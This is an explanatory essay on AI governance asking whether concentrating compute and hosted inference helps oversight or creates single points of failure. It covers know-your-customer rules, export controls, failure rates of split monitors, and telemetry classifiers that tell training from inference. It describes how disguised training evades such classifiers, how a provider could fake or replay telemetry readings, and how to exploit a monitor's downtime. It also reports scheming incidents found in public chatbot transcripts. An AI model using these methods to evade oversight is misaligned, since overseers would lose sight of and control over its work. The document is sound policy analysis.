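# Does centralising data and compute make AI use easier to oversee, or create single points of failure?

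## Who can see AI use, and what centralisation means

Most people who use a large AI model send their requests through a website or app to a company's data centre, where the model runs. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. Hosted inference happens on a provider's servers, where the provider can keep records. Local inference happens on hardware the user controls, such as a phone, laptop or private server, and usually relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

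A few companies handle most hosted inference. Some argue that this makes AI use easier to oversee, because those companies hold the records and can cut off a customer who does harm. Others argue that it creates single points of failure, components whose failure alone stops or corrupts the whole system. One outage, data breach or abuse of control can then affect everybody at once. Both arguments assume that people will keep using hosted models. If models that run on ordinary computers become good enough, much AI use may go unobserved, whatever governments decide about data centres.

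Visibility is what a given party can learn about who uses AI, for what and on which systems, and how soon it can learn this. The term comes from work on AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use it for information about who uses such agents, and where, why and how. They add that visibility alone is not enough, since the people an agent harms may have no power to intervene. Oversight therefore requires both visibility and the ability to act on it.

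### The path of a request

Suppose a recruiter pastes an applicant's CV into a hiring tool and asks for a summary. The software firm that owns the tool, the application company, passes the text to a model provider, which serves an AI model to other businesses. The model provider rents its machines from a compute provider, which owns AI hardware in data centres. The summary comes back the same way.

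The application company learns the most, because it has the recruiter's account, the CV, the question and the answer, and knows that the purpose is hiring. The model provider also receives the text, but its customer is the application company, so the request will normally come from that company's account rather than the recruiter's. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that users and application companies often expect privacy from whoever hosts the model, although hosts may still process the data anonymously for safety monitoring and commercial reasons.

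Whoever runs the model can in principle see every input and output, as Chan and colleagues point out, but may choose not to store them. An automatic filter can check messages as they pass and block them without keeping a log. In early 2024, some cloud companies offered certain customers language models with no logging, on condition that live monitoring for abuse stayed on; Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. But a live filter catches only what it can recognise at that moment. Detecting harm that builds up over months, such as a gradual bias in who gets hired, requires stored records.

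The compute provider is furthest from the recruiter and typically sees only metadata, meaning facts about a computing job without its content. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six commercial compute providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what such companies record. They collect customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, the type of hardware each customer rents and for how many hours, and figures on power consumption and traffic between machines. Some also measure how hard each chip is working. By design, they typically cannot inspect or retain customers' code and data. In the example, the compute provider knows that the model provider kept several thousand chips busy on Tuesday afternoon, but does not know about the recruiter.

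Each company's ability to act roughly matches what it can see. A compute provider can shut off a customer's whole account, but it cannot switch off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues rate shutting off accounts as highly feasible and already common, which is one reason they want compute providers to act as intermediaries for regulators. The model provider can refuse a single request or drop the software firm as a customer. Only the software firm is well placed to suspend the recruiter.

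Real chains are often shorter. OpenAI develops its models, hosts them and runs ChatGPT, so when someone uses ChatGPT directly, one company sees the account, the purpose and the content. A chain can also branch. If the hiring tool then books an interview through an online calendar, the calendar company sees the booking but not the CV.

### A provider's log is not yet public oversight

None of these records reaches a regulator by default. Governments and the public have very little information about how people use AI, according to Stein and colleagues, and the US Census Bureau surveys businesses to find out which have adopted it. Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could start requesting from the companies that host models: total inference volume, volume by industry and by region, and minutes of downtime per month. Application companies could report what their customers use the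 tools for. Hosts already have much of this data but may have commercial reasons to keep it private, since a breakdown by industry shows competitors where the gaps in the market are.

Heim and colleagues separate keeping a record from reporting it. A provider may store data and hand it over only in response to a warrant, or the law may require a report whenever a customer does something specified in advance. Chan and colleagues distinguish access to summary statistics, to individual records without names, and to records that identify the user. A regulator might also be allowed to search a whole database, to run only approved queries, or to request one record at a time with a compelling reason. "The government has access to the logs" could describe any of these arrangements, which differ greatly in what an official could find out and how quickly.

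The public sees even less, mostly what users choose to publish and what companies accidentally disclose. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to examine how far outsiders could detect AI systems that escape human control. Its main example of public monitoring at scale is a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The project searched more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had posted between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour. These transcripts are useful evidence, but because users chose which ones to post, they cannot show how common such incidents are in ordinary use.

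### Hardware, records and control

People use "centralisation" to mean three different things. Hardware is centralised when a few companies own most of the chips. Records are centralised when a few companies hold the logs of what people asked and what they got back. Control is centralised when a few companies can change the service, restrict it or turn it off.

The same company often owns the hardware, holds the user records and controls how the AI is used, but not always. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the deal at up to $15 billion a year, including part of a second site. xAI owns the hardware, but if the two companies divide information as landlord and tenant usually do, Anthropic holds the records of what Claude's users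 ask. They also have different kinds of control. Anthropic can suspend a user or alter the model, while xAI could in principle withdraw the machines but could not pick out one conversation.

The split is different on Microsoft's cloud service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control of that computing power, so the name on a model does not reliably show who can see or stop its use. A no-logging contract separates the three senses of centralisation again, because a large company keeps the hardware and control but need not keep any lasting record of content.

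The distinction matters for both arguments. Seeing misuse depends on records, or at least on live access to content, and stopping it depends on control. A fire in a data centre is a hardware problem, whereas a thief can copy a database of conversations however many buildings the chips are in. A government could spread AI over many more data centres and still leave one company holding all the logs.

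### How concentrated AI is now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch compares chips by their peak speed, which does not perfectly reflect real performance, and its data do not cover every owner.

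AI computing power is much less concentrated by use than by ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the dataset behind the estimate, lists rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI probably used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to things like recommendation systems, smaller model companies and open-weight models running in the cloud. Epoch calls these usage figures tentative. The leaders' share may rise quickly, however. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled.

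The available figures for chatbots count website visits. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put ChatGPT at 53.7% of visits to the major AI chatbots in 2026, down from 77.6% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. Google's Gemini rose from 7.3% to 26.7% over the same period. For 26 May 2026, PPC Land reported shares of 52.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for Anthropic's Claude.

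So hardware ownership has become more concentrated, while chatbot use has spread out a little. A regulator seeking records of more than three quarters of this traffic could have gone to one company in 2025 but would have needed two in 2026. Website visits also leave out a large part of AI use, including the recruiter's request, which reached the model through another company's software, and any use of models run on a laptop.

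### Four ways to deploy a model

Who can see a request depends mainly on where the software and the model each run. Bollinger and colleagues describe four arrangements for agents, and the same divisions apply to simpler tools.

In a cloud-hosted arrangement, an organisation runs an AI system for its own use in a computing environment it manages and calls a commercial model over the internet. In an embedded arrangement, the AI is part of a product that another company sells, like the hiring tool, and the same system may serve hundreds of clients. A part-local, part-hosted arrangement keeps files, memory and actions on the user's machine and runs the reasoning on a hosted model. Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code works this way. In a fully local arrangement, an open-weight model runs on the operator's own hardware and needs no outside service.

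| Arrangement | User or user's organisation | Software vendor and model provider | Compute provider | Regulators and public, without special access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted | Its own logs of prompts, answers and actions | Model provider: content of each call and the organisation's account, unless the contract rules out logging | Customer identity, billing and hardware use; normally no content | Almost nothing, barring leaks and badly secured dashboards |
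| Embedded in another company's software | A filtered report of its own activity | Vendor: activity across all its clients. Model provider: content of calls, usually under the vendor's account | As above | The vendor's general security standing; any list of software components it publishes |
| Part local, part hosted | Files, actions and screen contents on the machine | Model provider: what the software sends with each call | As above, for the hosted part only | In principle, connections to the model provider's servers, but not their content |
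| Fully local | Everything, if the operator keeps logs | Nothing | Nothing | Close to nothing |

In the embedded row, contrary to expectation, the organisation whose work is at stake sees less than its supplier does, and only the supplier can notice the same fault appearing at many clients at once. In the part-local row, the interviewees thought outsiders could feasibly monitor AI use by watching for connections to model providers. But so many programmers now use these services that an observer can learn little from the volume of traffic unless its scale or timing is unusual.

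In a common intermediate case, a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers. No model provider sees the requests, and the company holds any usage records, but the compute provider still has its metadata and can close the account. Open weights take AI use out of outsiders' view only when the hardware is private too.

At that point the hosts become what Stein and colleagues call "diffuse, small actors", and collecting usage data at scale becomes difficult. Proposals for governing AI through hardware mostly accept this gap deliberately. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of the 2024 report *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists excluding small-scale computing among the report's safeguards for privacy and against concentrated power. The exclusion matters little while small machines can run only weak models, but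 it matters more as those models improve. Monitoring hosted services could also widen the gap if people who dislike being watched, for good reasons or bad, move to local models in response. This movement is called displacement, and its size depends on what local models can do for the people considering the move.

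## The arguments for and against concentration

The first argument for concentration is about hardware. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find, count and withhold than software. Few companies make these chips or rent them out at scale, so a government that wants to know who is building or running a powerful model can start with a short list of firms.

Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies to airlines and banks. Aviation law requires airlines to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board certain people. Banks do similar work to combat money laundering. In both cases the state relies on a private company that already deals with the customer. Several jurisdictions already require cloud companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

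### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

A securer protects buildings, machines and networks from thieves and saboteurs. This protection matters for oversight because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model where the provider keeps no records. Heim and colleagues judge that current protection is probably good enough against opportunistic attackers, if customers also do their part, but not against persistent experts with ample resources.

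A record keeper stores information, most of which it already collects for billing. After an incident, investigators could use these records to trace a harmful system to the company that ran it. Governments could also receive anonymised totals showing how demand for computing power is changing.

A compute provider acting as a verifier checks what its customers claim. If the law required developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a developer told its provider that it was training several small models, the provider could compare this claim with how the chips were used and flag any mismatch. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference this way, which technical tests can check. Without seeing code and data, however, a provider could not confirm what a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a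 particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which hides a customer's program from the owner of the machine, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

An enforcer can deny machines to an unlicensed developer, slow a suspicious job while regulators investigate, or cut off the customer. It may act on its own checks or on information from the police.

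These roles are of limited use for overseeing AI use, since a compute provider's metadata would not reveal that a customer's user is writing fraudulent emails. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they think the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. The analogy is reasonable, because model providers are also few and can cut people off. But they would be reading what people write, which raises a much harder privacy question than counting chip-hours.

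### Know-your-customer checks and US law

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that companies renting out AI chips should have to establish who their customers are before serving them, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. They argue mainly that renting leaves the owner in control. The owner knows how much computing power each customer uses and can end access at any time, whereas a seller cannot take a chip back or decide how the buyer uses it.

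The checks would apply above a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer performs. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out this number without looking at anyone's data. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which they say cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers approaching the threshold would have to name their directors and ultimate owners and explain in general terms how they would use the computing power. The provider would report those who matched a government list of risk factors, such as unexplained funding or a place on the US trade blacklist.

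A public threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some clients split their money across accounts and days, a practice called structuring. Heim and colleagues reply that AI training is harder to split. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a developer facing a threshold just above the level used to train current models would have to divide the work among more than ten providers, and few providers have enough capacity. This reply does not apply to inference, because each request is a separate job and a customer can easily spread requests across many providers. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover inference.

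The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce proposed that US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), traces the proposal to a January 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and an October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Two months later, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

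In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, revived the know-your-customer idea as an export control. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced US chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in countries such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to prevent customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

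The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units on the bureau's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting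 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This rule differs from Egan and Heim's proposal in two ways. Its limit counts available capacity rather than calculations performed in training, so it also covers inference, with an exception for certain commercial recommendation systems. The nationality of the customer's owners triggers the check, so an American company could train or run a dangerous model in an American data centre without the rule requiring anyone to check its identity. The rule also doesn't give officials a regular view of what people use AI for.

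Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. The House of Representatives passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bureau now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster consider open to challenge. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Congress may also tighten the controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push to add stricter ones to the annual defence bill.

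### Consolidating chips in monitored data centres

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, asks whether governments could still halt the development of advanced AI if they came to think it too dangerous. He describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing power and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. To keep that option open, he wants governments to limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips now and encourage them to rent chips through the cloud instead.

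Barnett accepts that relatively few large data centres already hold most of the world's AI computing power, but he worries about the growing absolute number of chips elsewhere. If untracked chips are enough for one dangerous training run, their small share of the total matters little. High ownership shares, like those Epoch AI reports, therefore do not show that a government could find all the chips it needed to.

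Barnett's argument is much stronger for controlling training than for monitoring use. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett would let people keep using existing models, and would monitor inference only if somebody trained a model capable of catastrophe or of helping to build one. He thinks monitoring might be prohibitively difficult by then, because inspectors would have to track even small clusters.

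Restricting sales would still have some effect on everyday use, because compute providers could oversee the small companies that rent chips from them. But Barnett expects training thresholds to become less effective over time. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model, concentrating the large clusters would no longer be enough.

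### Attacks, coercion and collusion

Heim and colleagues concede much of the case against their own proposal. They accept that attackers have broken into large compute providers, and that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. They respond that large providers can afford guards, specialists and network defences that many customers could not afford on their own.

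This answer addresses how often attacks succeed, but not how much each one affects. Suppose ten small companies each hold a tenth of all records, and one large company could hold them all and suffer a tenth as many breaches as each small company. Moving everything to the large company would cut the average number of exposed records by 90%, but any breach could then expose everybody. Someone worried about ordinary data theft might prefer the large company, while someone worried about a national emergency might not.

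Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, object to concentrating inference at all. Companies need huge data centres to train a model, they argue, but people can then run it on their own machines. When a central service fails, all its customers go offline, whereas local models keep working and users' questions never leave the device or the office network. They claim that ordinary hardware can already handle 70 to 80% of business requests, but they base this on how fast such machines produce text, which does not show whether the text is good enough. Vinjam also has patents pending on parts of their proposed system.

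Local inference would not remove all single points of failure. In the system Vinjam and Narukulla describe, a few laboratories would still train the models and send updates to as many as a billion devices. A corrupted update could damage many of those devices at once, although customers would choose when to update, so some might notice the problem before installing it.

A government can also force a central company to cooperate. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts under a foreign intelligence law. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to assist the state. Heim and colleagues expect governments to have strong incentives to misuse any access an oversight scheme gives them. They suggest that US companies could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, and that confidential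 computing could prevent providers from reading customers' data and therefore from handing it over.

But a provider that cannot read a conversation for an intelligence agency also cannot read it to look for fraud. Confidential computing might let a customer prove one agreed fact, such as the size of a training run, but it is much less useful for discovering misuse that nobody defined in advance. Protection against coercion therefore reduces visibility, and how much depends on how precisely regulators can specify what they are looking for.

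Companies may also choose not to report. Many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do. Both sides then gain from rapid progress, which gives them unusually strong reasons to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues propose outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences for compute providers and limits on the closest partnerships. These measures would help, but they would also require regulators to monitor the compute providers they were relying on to oversee AI developers.

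### Surveillance and private power

Identity checks can reach far beyond the developers of powerful AI. The 2024 US proposal would have required cloud companies to verify every foreign customer, however small. In 2023, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security had criticised this approach, saying it would do little against cyberattacks and harm privacy. Heim and colleagues want checks only for the few companies that use very large amounts of computing power, and they note that European privacy law protects individuals' data more strictly than companies' data.

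That defence works because their scheme doesn't check ordinary people, but this also limits what it can catch. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models below their threshold already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they recommend other safeguards for these. A person who misuses a chatbot normally has a small account too. To find that person, a model provider has to examine conversations from large numbers of people who have done nothing wrong, and no compute threshold can exempt these people. The privacy argument for checking large compute customers therefore cannot justify scanning everyone's messages, which needs its own defence based on how much harm the scanning finds and who can see the results.

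Concentration also gives power to the companies that carry out the checks. Heim and colleagues warn that new duties could keep smaller competitors out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud companies. They expect this effect to be limited because the rules would apply only to providers and customers operating at very large scale. But competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers when the paper was written.

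Barnett's proposal has a similar difficulty. He lists the growing political influence of AI companies as one way governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Yet steering small buyers towards the cloud would send more money and customers to large technology companies, some of which develop advanced AI themselves. Barnett does not discuss this trade-off.

Private companies can use such power before any law requires it. Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, said it would stop selling to buyers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The bill behind the decision had not yet become law. Supporters of the restriction may welcome the speed, but a customer who loses access this way may have no regulator or court to appeal to.

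### What splitting the monitors buys

Many of these objections point towards dividing the work among several monitors. A simple calculation shows what that would achieve.

If all AI requests pass through one monitor that fails 1% of the time because of outages or broken software, no requests are monitored for about 88 hours a year. If the requests are instead divided equally among ten monitors, each of which also fails 1% of the time but for unrelated reasons, an average of 1% of requests still go unmonitored. But the chance that all ten fail at once is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which amounts to less than a trillionth of a second per year.

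In exchange, small gaps become more common. The chance that at least one of the ten monitors is down is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If faults occur at random and users stay where they are, this may be a good trade-off, because each gap usually covers only a tenth of requests. It is a bad trade-off if someone can find out which monitor is down and switch to it, because that person has an opening about 9.6% of the time instead of 1%.

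The figure of 10^-20 also depends on the failures being unrelated. Suppose instead that a tenth of each monitor's failures come from a cause that disables all ten together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Each monitor is still blind about 1% of the time, but all ten are blind together for 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Adding another ninety monitors would not reduce this number, because the shared cause would disable them too.

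| Arrangement | Average share of requests unseen | Chance that some requests are unseen | Chance that all requests are unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten monitors, unrelated failures | 1% | 9.6% | 10^-20 |
| Ten monitors, a tenth of failures shared | About 1% | 8.7% | About 0.1% |

Splitting still makes total blindness ten times rarer in the last row. The tenth is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect failures to share causes. Ten application companies may all use the same model provider, and ten model providers may rent from the same cloud company or rely on the same filtering software. A government can also give the same order to every company in its territory, so ten American monitors may offer little more protection against coercion than one. A regulator that wanted to make failures less related would have to look for differences in suppliers,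 software and jurisdiction, because counting companies does not reveal them.

If ten monitors each hold a full copy of the records, they will miss a request only if all ten fail. But if each has a 1% chance of leaking its records in a given year, and the leaks are unrelated, the chance that at least one leaks the whole collection rises to 9.6%. Dividing the records among them avoids this, but makes patterns harder to notice, since a person who sends a few suspicious requests to each of ten companies may look harmless to all of them. Egan and Heim want compute providers to share information for this reason, although US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

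### Willing watchers, read records and hosted use

The calculation so far assumes that a working monitor will report what it sees. A company that loses revenue whenever it reports a customer has a reason to look less carefully, and ten companies in the same position may all do so. This would be a common-cause failure without a technical fault. Independent inspectors could reduce the problem if they had access and a reason to use it, which depends on the particular institutions.

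Somebody also has to read the records. US law required banks to report certain transactions from 1972, but Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the duty until 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. For those 13 years, the government knew much less than the law suggested. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Overseeing AI through compute providers would involve far fewer companies, though anyone reading the content of AI conversations would have far more material to review.

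Finally, centralised oversight requires AI use to stay on servers that overseers can reach. Customers may move to a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues want an international agreement, or they may run models on their own machines. Suppose a central monitor works 99% of the time and detects all harmful use on the servers while it works, but 30% of harmful use takes place locally. The monitor would detect about 69% of all harmful use. Making it perfectly reliable would raise this only to 70%, and splitting it into ten would leave the average unchanged. If the people with the most to hide are also the most likely to leave the monitored servers, the monitor might cover most AI use and still miss most of the harm. The 30% is invented, and the real share depends on what local models can do and how people respond to being watched, not on how monitors are designed.

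## Technical tests of what a central operator can detect

A central monitoring system can run without interruption and still fail to recognise what people are using AI for. Its ability to do so depends partly on how closely the operator looks. A compute provider can measure how hard its chips are working without reading customers' data. A model provider can scan every message with software, or sort millions of conversations by topic. Closer inspection reveals more about how people use AI, but it also intrudes further on their privacy.

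### How much computing, and what kind

The simplest measurement needs only a bill. Heim and colleagues call it compute accounting. A provider multiplies the number of chips a customer rents by their top speed, by the rental time, and by the share of top speed that chips usually reach in practice:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that speed, the chips perform about 10^24 operations in total. No single job can have used more than that, and the customer may have run many small jobs instead. The 2023 presidential order on AI set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching this threshold would take tens of thousands of leading chips about three months.

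A provider can also measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips count the instructions they execute, and power meters and network switches show how busy a cluster is, though power use is not exactly proportional to the work done. For inference, the total compute roughly indicates how many copies of a model a customer is running and how fast.

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the clusters it rents out that are large enough to train a leading model. It would then collect readings from known jobs on those clusters and use them to write rules or train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. The provider could then compare a customer's stated purpose with the resulting classification, and investigate if the two disagree or the classification is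 uncertain.

Large training runs should be fairly easy to recognise. Heim and colleagues expect them to keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy and to send data between machines in regular patterns, while exchanging little data with the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users all day.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used hardware readings to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this figure would hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers who built the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

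A more recent test used a wider range of chips and included deliberate attempts to fool its classifier. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They took readings a second apart, such as power, temperature and memory use. The chips produce these readings anyway, so the monitoring did not slow the jobs down or expose anyone's code or data. The classifier was 98.2% accurate at deciding whether a job was training. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

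This success is possible because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much calculation as running the model on the same text. The extra calculation is needed to work out how to adjust the model's parameters. A customer can spread it out or mix it with other work, but cannot train without doing it.

Most alarms could still be false in ordinary use. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would catch about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Their test did not have this problem because well over half of the runs were training. A provider could flag only the clearest cases, but it would then miss more training. Alternatively, it could check only customers with enough chips for a large run, as Heim and colleagues suggest.

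Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of disguising training jobs and improving the classifier. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy against kinds of disguise it had not seen before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that ran on several chips, but only 43 to 87% of disguised jobs designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The multi-chip result is encouraging because leading models need many chips, but the largest test used eight and a real training run may use tens of thousands.

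These results also depend on who is being watched. A customer renting a machine cannot normally alter the readings, because the compute provider controls the machine's basic software. When a government is watching the provider, the provider still has that control and could send invented readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and say that to watch the hardware's owner, inspectors would need chips whose counters the owner cannot alter, readings signed so that nobody can replace them on the way, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) starts from the same weakness and tests whether the time a chip takes to complete set tasks can reveal that it is also doing other work.

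Another option is to measure from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Using 930 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other programs, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. When they trained a classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the other 48 to 88% of the time, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect a brief dip in power during training.

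A provider cannot fake the current in its cables as easily as it can fake a software reading. But inspectors would need physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site. Nobody yet knows how well a method tested on one chip transfers to other hardware.

Distinguishing training from inference would be worth the effort mainly for checking compliance with an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a report in 2024 on ways to verify such an agreement. A later proposal by Scher and colleagues, as Rahman and Tajdari describe it, would restrict or ban training above certain thresholds while still allowing inference, so inspectors could enforce it only if they could tell the two apart. Barnett's plan for monitored data centres has the same requirement. Rahman and Barnett also work at the institute.

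Telling training from inference does little to help oversee how AI is used, since the recruiter's summary and a fraudster's emails are both inference. The two may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that classifiers depend on training and inference leaving different traces, which may become more alike as the two processes converge.

More detailed metadata could reveal more about how customers use a model. Many large models pass each piece of text through only a few of their internal components, known as experts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses logging which experts each request activates. These logs could show whether a customer mostly wants code, factual answers or long chains of reasoning, but none of the major providers Ansari studied offers them to customers. The logs may reveal far more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp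 cite research that reconstructed users' text from records of which experts a model used, so regulators should not assume that records without text are harmless to privacy.

### Filters that read each message

A model provider can learn much more by examining the text itself. The usual tool is another classifier, often a smaller AI model, that reads each request or answer and scores it for various kinds of harm. The provider sets the threshold score for blocking the message or flagging the account. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless messages.

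Ansari compared the filters at four large providers in May 2026 and found four different designs. Amazon sells an adjustable filter to companies that use models through its cloud. Anthropic enforces its own rules on its servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that application companies can choose to call. Google lets customers set how strictly it blocks each of four kinds of harm, but they cannot switch off its filter for child sexual abuse material. A legal requirement to "filter outputs" could therefore mean different things at each provider, and a customer refused by one may find another more permissive.

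Rare harms cause the same false-alarm problem as rare training runs. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches every harmful one but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It will flag about ten harmless conversations for each harmful one. The provider then has to have someone read the flagged conversations or act on alarms it knows are mostly wrong.

Filters also screen for predefined kinds of harm, usually in one message or conversation at a time. A hundred accounts may be working together, each making a harmless-looking request, and no individual message will reveal the coordination.

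### Clio and the search for unexpected uses

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics without a person reading the conversations.

An AI model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. A second program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts these lists into clusters by placing each one with the nearest cluster average. Another model writes a title and short description for each cluster, and the system arranges the clusters under broader headings. Analysts can start with a heading such as "writing assistance" and work down to a topic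 such as help with a dark comedy.

To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or come from too few accounts. After one model writes the descriptions, another checks them and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Clio treats information as private if it could identify a single person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio put 94% of them in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large provider could easily afford to run Clio often.

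The 94% shows that Clio is good at sorting conversations by subject. It does not measure how often Clio finds misuse, which is harder because people who misuse AI may hide their purpose. Artificial conversations written to fit a category are also probably tidier than real ones. An error in the first summary can carry through the later steps, which group and describe the summaries rather than the original conversations.

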